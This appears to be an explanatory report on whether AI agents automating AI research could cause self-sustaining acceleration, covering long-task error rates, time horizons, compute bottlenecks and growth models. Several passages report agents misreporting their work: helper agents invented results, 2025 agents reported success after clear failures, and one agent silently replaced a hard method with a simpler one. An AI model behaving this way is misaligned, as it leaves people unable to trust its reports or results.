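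Even so, the two pauses, about 25 days in total, were too short to explain why no takeoff has appeared in the public scores. At the frontier's pace of 14 ECI points a year, a complete stop for that long would hold the top score back by about one point, roughly as much as a model's score can shift when Epoch AI recalculates the index. The tighter restrictions that remain could hold scores back more over time, especially if researchers have to wait longer for approval or work with weaker agents.

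## How well models judge their own work on long tasks

If a researcher loads the wrong dataset on Monday and nobody notices, most of what she measures by Friday will be worthless. An agent that makes the same mistake can produce as much worthless work in an afternoon. At OpenAI, people still correct or redirect agents during most of the longer tasks that succeed. They can stop only if the agents catch more of their own errors.

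Agents already catch bugs and false figures fairly well, and they do best when a program can score the result. They are much worse at changing their approach when a whole project has gone wrong, even after they have rejected it several times in their own reviews.

### How unnoticed errors add up

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, such as editing a file or starting a training run, and an agent gets 2% of its steps wrong. If any uncorrected error ruins the result, the chance of success is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If the agent finds and repairs half of its errors, only 1% of steps leave a lasting one, and the chance of success rises to 37%. In general, with an error rate of e per step, a share c of errors repaired, and n steps:

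chance of success = (1 − e(1 − c))^n

| Share of errors repaired | Success on 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 34 |
| 50% | 37% | 69 |
| 90% | 82% | 346 |
| 99% | 98% | about 3,500 |

The agent makes mistakes equally often in every row, yet in the last row it can handle tasks about 100 times as long as in the first. Better self-checking can therefore lengthen an agent's time horizon a lot even if the agent gets no better at the individual steps. But if it repairs 98% of its errors instead of 99%, the length of task it can handle halves.

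In real work, many errors do little harm. But an agent can also mistake good work for bad and waste time redoing it. A reviewer that rejects everything catches every error, but its verdicts don't help in deciding what to keep.

### Why 80% horizons are so short

The same reasoning works with time instead of steps. If the risk of a fatal error is the same in every minute of work, the chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. For a task of length t and a model with a 50% horizon of h:

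p = 0.5^(t/h)

If a model fails at a constant rate, it succeeds 25% of the time on tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, and 12.5% of the time on tasks three times as long. Its 80% horizon is then h × log(0.8)/log(0.5), where h is the 50% horizon. This is about 0.32h, or roughly a third of the 50% horizon.

The measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is much wider than the formula predicts. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, it estimated a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, while the formula predicts 93 minutes at 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about twelve hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour, while the formula predicts almost four. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about three hours, while the formula predicts five or more.

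The table compares the formula with a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through its two figures for Opus 4.5.

| Task length | Success at a constant failure rate | Success on the METR-type curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 9.6 hours | 25% | 40% |
| 19 hours | 6% | 31% |

Opus 4.5 did worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, and the curve implies that it would do better on long ones. (The last two rows are an extrapolation, since METR had few tasks that long.)

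The simplest explanation is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for the model. Suppose each half of the tasks follows the formula exactly, but the model's 50% horizon is 45 minutes on one half, perhaps because those tasks call for something it is bad at, and 60 hours on the other. Together, the two halves give a success rate of 83% at 27 minutes and 48% at 289 minutes, close to what METR found. The wide gap would then mean that success depends more on what the task is than on how long it is.

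Faulty tests could also widen the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. If failures come at a constant rate, the 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, but this falls to 0.20 if 10% of tasks also have a broken scoring program that no answer can pass. Wrong estimates of how long tasks take people would also flatten the curve of success rate against task length, because some "short" tasks would really be long.

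The failure rate may drop as the work goes on. An agent might misread the assignment in the first few minutes but recover from most later slips. Its 80% horizon could then be low even if it were good at correcting itself. Time horizons can't show whether this happens, because they depend only on whether each run succeeded. To find out, someone would have to read the failed runs and mark where each one first went wrong.

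An 80% success rate is too low for chaining tasks together unchecked. If ten tasks depend on each other and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 11% of the time. For the chain to succeed 80% of the time, each task would need a success rate of almost 98%.

### When a program keeps score

An agent needs far less judgement of its own when a program can check whether its last change helped. In the task where models speed up the training of a small language model, the new code has to pass fixed correctness checks, and a timer measures its speed. The agent therefore drops a bad idea after one attempt. Anthropic reports that the average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's later rerun on identical hardware gave 61. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4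 times. These multiples depend on how slow the starting code is, so Anthropic advises using them only to compare models with each other and with people.

Agents also had a score to guide them when they far outperformed two researchers at getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They could propose a hypothesis, test it and share the result with other agents, and they used the score to decide which ideas to keep.

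The agents' score did not show whether their method would work outside the test, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. A method that suits only the small models in the experiment can raise the score as much as one that works everywhere, so an agent would have to check separately which kind it had found, as a careful researcher would.

Scores also make unreliable agents more useful, because a company can try several times. If an agent succeeds on 35% of a certain kind of task, three independent attempts give a 73% chance of at least one success, and the score shows which attempt to keep. Without a score, someone has to judge the three results, and a confident wrong answer can look as good as the right one. (The real gain is smaller if an agent tends to fail on the same tasks every time, as the wide gap between the horizons suggests it might.)

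### Two research questions with no score

Much of the evidence that agents can do research without a score comes from AI-written papers that passed peer review, and this evidence is weak. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has twice had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. A developer can also generate dozens of papers, submit them all and announce only the one that was accepted.

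Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and had the papers' own authors grade the results as they would when reviewing for a conference. The agents could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

One question was whether researchers can break a chatbot's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect, without knowing the right answers, that a model for tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented chips for experiments and full access to the web.

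The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but that never happened. People intervened only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable drafts.

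The authors rejected both papers, scoring the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They thought the agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own first approaches. But the agents tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them when the tests failed. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it sought could work, an argument the reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy.

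An idea that fails a weak test may still be right. Both agents began with their most ambitious hypotheses and dropped ideas too easily, so they were bound to end up with their least interesting ones. In terms of the formula for accumulating errors, the fatal mistake came early, and the agents spent the remaining days building on it.

### Criticism that changed nothing

The agents had plenty of warning about problems in their papers. Each could send its draft to a second agent, which saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it eventually raised many of the same objections as the human experts. For example, it pointed out that the traits were hand-picked and that six failed attempts do not prove a detector impossible.

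The two agents responded to the objections by adding caveats and making smaller claims. They gave the worst objections no more weight than the minor ones, and neither agent started over. One outside reviewing tool gave a more favorable review than the rest, and both agents cited it in their final reports. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Despite this failure, the agents did check some of their work. Log analysis found five cases in which helper agents had invented or misreported results. The main agent had been told to double-check them, and it caught all five. When a repeat experiment seemed to overturn one paper's main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had hidden or faked results to get a better grade.

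The difference seems to be how much work a repair would have taken. An agent can replace a false figure with the right one and keep the rest of the project, but admitting that the project rests on the wrong experiments means throwing away days of work and thinking of something better. The agents could have handed the question to a helper that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely did. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to blame a lack of creativity, poor judgement or fixation on the first approach.

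It is also unclear how good the automated reviewer was. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. It was also too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" where the experts saw no case for acceptance. The obvious next step is to give it a mixture of strong and weak papers without saying which is which. If it can tell them apart, companies could use its verdicts as a reward in reinforcement learning to train models to produce better research. Kirgis and colleagues also point to this possibility, which would provide a score for some research that now lacks one.

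### How far to trust the two rejections

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the study team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as they acknowledge, and the team had to make many design choices. A second test gives the findings some support. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on the table question in OpenAI's own agent software, spent its $3,000 in just over two days and failed in most of the same ways, though it did find more realistic data.

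The design may have pushed the agents toward weak negative results, because they had to hand in a paper and could not report failure. A software bug also forced one agent to restart its session 14 times and the other five times, and each restart erased some of the agent's working memory. The agent with fewer restarts did not produce a clearly better paper, so the restarts probably weren't the main problem.

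The study's biggest gap is that nobody gave a person the same six days. The original researchers had months, and many good researchers would fail to produce a publishable answer in under a week. The study therefore shows that the agents fell short of the standard of a top conference, but not how they compare with a person on the same deadline. Still, one agent declared its work finished seven hours early, with half its budget left and after several rejections, which a person would probably not have done.

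Claude Fable 5 was stronger than Opus 4.8 at the time, but Kirgis and colleagues could not test it as a researcher because Anthropic had deliberately limited what it could do in frontier AI research. They did ask it to improve the agents' instructions after the pilot runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single run, much the same mistake the agents made with their hypotheses.

### Four attempts with older models

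Models from 2025 were worse at noticing that they had failed. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper with almost no human help. Agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and assessed the work, while Claude Code wrote and ran the programs. Three attempts failed, and the fourth led to a paper at a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

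One failed attempt was supposed to combine two complicated methods. Training was so slow that it finished less than 1% of its steps in an hour. The coding agent treated this as an error and replaced the central method with a simpler, standard one. The experiment then ran, but it no longer tested the original idea. The assessing agent noticed this afterward, and also noticed that the test had been too easy, because the new method and the old one had both scored almost perfectly.

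The agents let other errors through. In one case, they went ahead with a comparison even though the standard method was performing 95% below its published results, which made the comparison meaningless. Even in the successful attempt, they didn't notice that some of the output was degenerate until a person stepped in. They also repeatedly reported success after clear failures.

Trehan and Chopra attribute much of this to the assessing agent's reliance on reports written by the coding agent instead of the raw experiment logs. A problem that the coding agent missed is also missing from its report, so a check based on the report will miss it too. Having the assessor read the raw logs is an easy fix that doesn't require a better model.

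The agents of mid-2026 were more honest about bad results than the agents of 2025. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and they reported their failures. The two studies used different tasks and software, so better models may not explain all of the improvement. But an agent that knows its paper is weak can at least try to fix it, and the agents of 2025 often didn't know.

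### Judging the next step

Anthropic's next-step test measures a smaller part of the same skill. It used research sessions from January to March 2026 on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic's models did fairly well at points where the researcher had taken a detour, and much worse where the researcher had chosen a good next step.

The percentages are hard to interpret because of how Anthropic picked the moments. Suppose there are always two sensible next steps, one better than the other, and a model chooses between them at random. On the first set of moments, where the researcher chose the worse step, the model would win half the time and tie the other half. On the second set, where she chose the better one, it would tie or lose. Neither result therefore shows whether models choose better than people overall, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they do. The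 rise on the first set, from 51% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 64% with Mythos Preview, is more informative because the moments were the same for every model.

The judge, another Claude model, was given the outcome of the researcher's choice but had to predict the outcome of the model's suggestion. This counts against the researcher when her choice went badly and in her favor when it went well. Anthropic ran the second set to check whether the judge always sides with Claude. The result rules that out, but the judge could still have a milder preference for Claude's suggestions.

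The test also leaves out the hard part of long tasks, which is being willing to give up one's own work. The model read someone else's work and suggested what to do next. The automated reviewer in the study by Kirgis and colleagues was also judging work it had not produced, and it did fairly well. The problems arose when the agent that had written the paper had to act on the advice.

### Whether the limit is receding

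The best evidence of improvement is that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks at Anthropic has risen steeply, to 76%. Successful sessions needed no corrections, so the rise suggests that Claude is catching more of its own mistakes or making fewer. But the rate can leave out errors discovered only after a session ends, and those do the most damage in long projects.

Anthropic also argues that research taste may be like explaining why a joke is funny or working out what another person believes, which models used to do badly and then became good at. That is possible, but the same argument applies to anything models cannot yet do, so it is little help in predicting when they will acquire research taste.

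Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports an argument from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but by the autumn of 2026 they were producing results on famous open problems. Patel thinks the same thing can happen in AI research because, like mathematics, it has many unclaimed results within reach of someone persistent enough. The comparison is strongest for research that a program can score, just as a computer can check every line of a formal proof. It is weaker for deciding which experiments are worth running, because no program can check that.

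Naam draws the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's records. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but, according to Noahpinion's summary, thinks agents can still automate only short chunks of the research. He estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI, far shorter than the benchmarks suggest. He attributes the gap partly to selection, because benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, and ordinary work is messier.

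In October, the agents at OpenAI succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours and 35% of tasks of four to eight, even though Naam estimates their 80% horizon at only sixteen minutes. If failures came at a constant rate, those success rates would imply an 80% horizon of roughly 50 to 75 minutes, three to five times his estimate. METR's figures for Opus 4.5 show a gap of similar size. In both cases, agents fail more often on short tasks and succeed more often on long ones than a constant failure rate would predict.

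Human help explains part of the pattern at OpenAI, because people step in more often on harder tasks. The records may also overstate how well the agents did on tasks of every length. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and counted only tasks whose outcomes it could determine. That probably leaves out much of the open-ended research, where it may take months to learn whether an answer was right.

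The relevant time horizon depends on how easily someone can check the result. If a test script shows within a minute whether the agent succeeded, a 35% success rate on a six-hour task is very useful, and Naam's 16 minutes is too pessimistic. If the only way to check an answer is to redo the research, even an 80% success rate is poor.

The effect on AI progress depends on how much of their research companies can turn into scored tasks. Anthropic thinks most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. Scored and open-ended work are also hard to separate within one project. An agent could spend a week tuning a filter that drops already-solved problems and raise the test score every day, but someone would still have to judge whether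 the test was fair.

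## Limits set by computing power, data and diminishing returns

Even if agents could judge whether a test was fair, choose the next experiment and check every line of code without a researcher's help, they would still need chips for their experiments and ideas worth testing. For many skills, they would also need data that nobody has collected.

### Where the chips go

AI companies use most of their research computing power for training that does not directly shape the weights of a released model. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate by Epoch AI that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The proportion seems to be similar at Chinese companies.

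The 90% figure probably overstates the compute used to try out ideas, because it may include other uses that outsiders don't know about. It also doesn't prove that experiments are a bottleneck. OpenAI evidently found them worth paying for, but it might have managed with fewer if its researchers had thought harder about each one.

AI agents use the same chips as research experiments, so a company with a fixed number of chips can add agents only by running fewer experiments or smaller training runs. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

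### How far thinking can replace experiments

Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a formula that combines two inputs:

R = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here L is research labour, whether from people or agents, E is experiment compute, R is the research effort they produce together, and a is the weight on labour. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, which is usually expressed as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, the scarce input limits R, however much of the other is added.

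The table starts with one unit of each input and a = 0.5, then adds labour while compute stays fixed.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

For the first tenfold increase in labour, the three cases differ by a factor of less than two and a half, but beyond that they diverge widely. At σ = 0.5, a hundred times the labour is hardly better than ten times, and a company could never double its research effort just by adding AI agents, however many it ran or however capable they were.

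This is also a reason to be careful with the exponents of 0.4 and 0.55 that link researchers' productivity to the pace of progress. A fixed exponent corresponds to σ = 1. At σ = 0.5, 1% more labour adds 0.5% to research effort at the start, but only 0.09% once labour has grown tenfold. An exponent that fits today's data could be much too high if there are far more agents in the future.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from what companies buy. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably easy to substitute for each other. From 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, they got σ = 2.58. If that estimate is right, AI agents' work could largely make up for a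 shortage of chips.

A second version of the analysis assumed that research needs experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. This reverses the price trend. If chips become ten times cheaper but the largest model needs a hundred times more computing, an experiment of that size costs ten times more. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

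The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that research compute was nine times as large as the compute for final training runs. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant. But assuming a constant ratio also fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, one of the two inputs whose effects the second version is supposed to separate. The first version is also fragile, because σ dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. Both later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the findings inconclusive.

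### Cheaper experiments or bigger ones

Researchers could run more experiments on the same stock of chips as algorithms improve. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson point out that with better algorithms, experiments need less computing power, as do final training runs. If a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that level.

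They also expect automated researchers to get more out of each experiment by catching bugs before a run starts and stopping it once the answer is clear. Small runs can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Some research, such as work on prompts and on the software around a model, needs few chips.

More efficient algorithms get around the limit on computing power only if experiments on the scale of earlier models remain informative, or if researchers keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs. Suppose a company has enough chips for nine experiments the size of its best model, and then its algorithms become twice as efficient. It can now run eighteen experiments at the old level of capability. But it will also use the better algorithms to train a stronger model, and it can still run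 only nine experiments at the new level. Whitfill and Wu make this point about their second version.

Training time could also become a limit, since the largest runs take months. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to finish sooner. With a 30-fold gain, it could cut training time to a third and still train a model with ten times as much effective computing. Using gains this way would slow an acceleration but not necessarily stop it.

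### Gains that appear only at large scale

Extrapolating from small training runs works badly if the best ideas show their value only in large ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) treated an improvement as worth about the same at any scale, because it found little evidence in the historical data that the value changed with scale. It estimated that training efficiency rose by a factor of about 22,000 from 2012 to 2023.

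Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, went looking for that gain by experiment. They took a small modern language model and removed improvements from it one at a time. Most turned out to be worth less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the separate results predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older kind of network, the LSTM, but the measured gain was only 7.9-fold because the improvements overlapped. (An agent that tests its ideas one by one could overestimate their combined value in the same way.)

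Much of the missing gain seems to come from two changes whose value grows with scale. The first was the switch from the LSTM, which reads text one word after another, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In small experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The second was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training runs of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, they attribute 88% of it to these two changes.

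If they are right, part of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from growth in the number of chips and would stop if that growth stopped. Cunningham and colleagues put the rates implied by this work at 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of about 98 and eight.

The extrapolation is long, though, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters. The results also depend heavily on using the LSTM as the starting point.

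The same history offers evidence both for and against relying on small experiments. The transformer's growing advantage was already visible in tiny models, so someone who compared several sizes could have spotted it without a very large training run. But the earlier rule for dividing compute, published in 2020, was wrong partly because it was based on models that were too small, and nobody corrected it until 2022. Agents that never ran large experiments might repeat that kind of mistake and have no way to discover it.

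Eth and Davidson concede in their report for Forethought that researchers may have been picking the easy improvements at each new scale, which they couldn't do with fixed hardware. Mainly because of this hardware limit, Eth and Davidson halved their estimate of the return on research. They had estimated that doubling all the research done so far would produce one to four doublings in the power of AI software, and they lowered that to between 0.5 and 2.

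### Low apples and high ones

Improvements may also run out, or at least the ones that agents can find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare them to apples on a tree. Agents pick quickly but can reach only the low apples, a share λ of the total. People pick slowly but can reach them all. With spending of x_A on agents and x_H on people, who find apples at rates r_A and r_H:

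share of apples left = λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term represents the low apples, which both agents and people can pick, and the second represents the high ones. In a hypothetical example, agents can reach 40% of the apples and find those ten times as fast as people do.

| Budget | Picked by agents alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 35% | 18% |
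| 5 | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |

On a budget of one unit, agents appear two and a half times as good as people, but they stop making progress long before the budget reaches ten units. A company therefore can't get two researchers' worth of work by running one researcher's worth of agents twice. Cunningham and Shetty guess that in March 2026 agents could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as a professional would in a week to a month, and would then stop making progress.

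Once agents have found the easy improvements, people continue to make progress at the same proportional rate as before. A new model that can find harder improvements therefore produces a jump followed by a return to the old pace, much like the pattern after Claude Mythos Preview. If such models arrive every few months, the jumps would look like smooth, faster progress, which would last only as long as each new model could find improvements that the previous one couldn't.

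Running more copies of an agent doesn't help with this, because they all have the same limit on what they can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model based on a similar distinction between getting more AI research from the same chips and reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. By design, the model omits the computing power used for experiments, so its results can't show whether a shortage of chips would stop an acceleration.

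### What agents found on NanoGPT

METR (2026) uses the term "expenditure horizon" for the budget at which people catch up with an agent, about five units in the example. METR measured it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

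METR first needed to know how much human progress cost. Two leading contestants estimated that six of their records had taken about 140 hours of work and yielded a 9.8% improvement. From this and a rougher estimate for all the records, METR estimated that each 1% improvement took 16 hours of work, or about $2,500. It then gave six models budgets of up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, to improve on a record of 85.56 seconds from March 2026.

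The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%, with expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300 respectively. The human contestants' work was worth roughly $250,000. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about half of GPT-5.5's speed-up and 60% of Opus 4.8's. He rejected tricks such as stopping the training as soon as it first reached the target, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". One of the best human contributions, a new training method called Muon, had cut the time by 21% and spread to much larger models.

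The horizons depend heavily on the cost of human work. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR also started from a record that already contained some AI-made improvements, so agents had probably already found a few of the easier ones. And it tested agents working alone, so the results don't include what agents add when a person uses them well.

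Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the agents' costs, although METR thinks its setup encouraged waste. The two contestants had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and one of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." This is evidence against a general shortage of experiments, but it is weak evidence about the largest models, because a NanoGPT run takes a minute and a half, while testing some ideas about frontier training costs millions of dollars.

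For human contestants on NanoGPT, the cost of a 1% gain changed surprisingly little as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, though METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Earlier gains had cost only about $200 per 1%, because contestants were importing known techniques. The cost rose about twelvefold once they had to invent their own.

### Why speeding up one part stalls

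Agents find some parts of model training much easier to improve than others, and this can produce a growth spurt. If training consists of two necessary processes whose computing costs add up, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each part:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose both parts start at 2, so A is 1. Agents then double A₂ every six months and never improve A₁.

| Months | A₂ | Overall efficiency | Gain over six months |
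|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | |
| 6 | 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 12 | 8 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 18 | 16 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 24 | 32 | 1.88 | 6% |

This is Amdahl's law applied to computing costs instead of working time. The agents are as productive in the second year as in the first, but overall efficiency can never exceed 2.

Progress over the first six months alone could look like a takeoff, but the speed-up would last only if agents also began improving the part they do not yet improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where results are easy to verify, such as in running a finished model more efficiently, and smaller ones in designing new networks. Cunningham and Shetty also think pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from text, is hard for agents because it takes so long to find out whether a change works at scale.

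### Skills that need contact with the world

Even a company with enough chips and ideas might find that its models improve mainly at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from broad capability, which matters to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop in which models help with research that produces better models needs only narrow capability. Scores on benchmarks that a program can check could then rise steeply while AI improved only slowly at most other work.

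In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026), a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues that full automation of AI research would produce this result. In his view, models become good at what they can practise. Code is unusual because the internet contains the work itself, while for most jobs it contains only text about the work. Learning those jobs from such text is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Reed argues that learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no relevant examples.

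Reed doesn't think simulations can fill the gap. To build a useful simulation of a negotiation, agents would have to know what makes a negotiation succeed, which is what they are trying to learn. Some of the information, such as whether customers will buy a new product, doesn't exist until people act. Reed notes that even in coding, human maintainers would turn down almost half of the solutions that pass one popular benchmark's automatic checks.

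The argument may also apply to AI research. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, Reed adds that running huge computing clusters and making chips are skills people learn on the job. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, gathering enough recordings would take months, and the first attempt to train on them would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI models, says a shortage of human experts already limits how fast it can make these environments.

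The best reply is that people learn from very little data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of the practice that Waymo's self-driving cars needed. Davidson expects automated researchers to find a similarly efficient way of learning. If a model trained this way could quickly pick up law, computer games and drug discovery, it would probably have a general ability to learn, and a small amount of real-world data might be enough to confirm that. He also expects money to help. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and by some guesses about 20% of their compute goes to generating data.

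This weakens Reed's point about having zero examples, because a fast enough learner could collect its first examples on the job. But the teenager's 20 hours come after sixteen years of moving around in the world and watching traffic, and it is unclear how much of that experience a model could get from digital environments. Reed also doubts that agents in a data centre could tell which of two learning methods was better without a wide range of real problems to try them on. The agents could at least train on some digital fields and test on others. Success would be good evidence about other digital work, but much weaker evidence about surgery or running a factory, where practice is slow and mistakes have serious consequences.

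## When faster research would sustain itself

Shortages of chips, data and easy ideas weaken the loop from AI research to better AI, but the loop could still keep speeding up by itself if each gain raises research productivity faster than it makes the next gain harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues express this as a condition with three factors and give rough estimates for it.

### The condition

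Suppose researchers at an AI company make training 1% more efficient. The company can now train a slightly better model on the same chips, and the better model helps its researchers get more done. But the easiest improvement is gone, so the next 1% takes more work. If the better model speeds up research by more than the added difficulty slows it down, progress speeds up. Otherwise progress slows down, unless the company adds staff or chips.

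In symbols, let A be algorithmic efficiency, C capability and R research effort, which combines people, agents and experiments. In a simple version of the model:

growth rate of A = R^a / A^b

More effort speeds up progress, to a degree set by a, and past progress slows it down, to a degree set by b. Now suppose that research effort grows with capability as C^u, and capability grows with efficiency as A^c. Substituting both gives:

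growth rate of A = A^(a·u·c − b)

With staff and chips fixed, the growth rate rises along with A only if a·u·c is greater than b. Dividing by b gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

(a/b) × u × c > 1

The first factor, a/b, is the return to research, meaning the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises if research effort rises by 1% and stays there. The second, u, measures how strongly research effort responds to capability, and the third, c, measures how strongly capability responds to efficiency. If the product of the three is exactly 1, growth is steady and exponential. All three factors can change over time, so a loop can pass the threshold and later fall back below it, producing a growth spurt.

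### Where the numbers come from

If efficiency has grown at a steady rate for years, extra research effort must have just offset the extra difficulty, so the return to research equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the growth of effort by weighting each input's growth by its share of research spending. This assumes that companies spend sensibly, so that an input's share of the budget reflects how much it contributes.

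Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's supply of AI computing power about 3.3-fold. According to one estimate, researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff grew 2.5-fold a year, and we give staff a weight of one-third and computing power two-thirds, research effort grew about threefold a year (2.5^(1/3) × 3.3^(2/3) ≈ 3). Algorithmic efficiency also triples every year, according to a 2024 estimate, so the return on research effort is about 1.

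The response of capability to efficiency is the best measured of the three. Across models, a tenfold increase in training compute is associated with about 15 more points on the ECI. Cunningham and colleagues assume that an efficiency gain has the same effect as an equal gain in compute, so a 1% efficiency gain adds about 0.065 points. In their notation c is 6.5, because they define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI score. Another scale would change c and u but not their product. The assumption fails if some improvements help mainly at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

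There is almost no evidence on how much research effort increases as AI becomes more capable. One way to estimate this is to survey uplift, and another is to multiply the value of a better agent by the share of research spending that goes on running agents. Cunningham and colleagues infer from a 2023 Epoch AI study that a gain of one ECI point is equivalent to giving agents 15% to 30% more computing power. But the study is old, and no company publishes the spending share.

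### A loop at little more than half strength

Because the response of research effort is so uncertain, Cunningham and colleagues worked out how large it would need to be. Training that is 1% more efficient adds 0.065 ECI points, and with a return of 1, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1%. A whole point must therefore raise it by about 15%:

u > 1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.154

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

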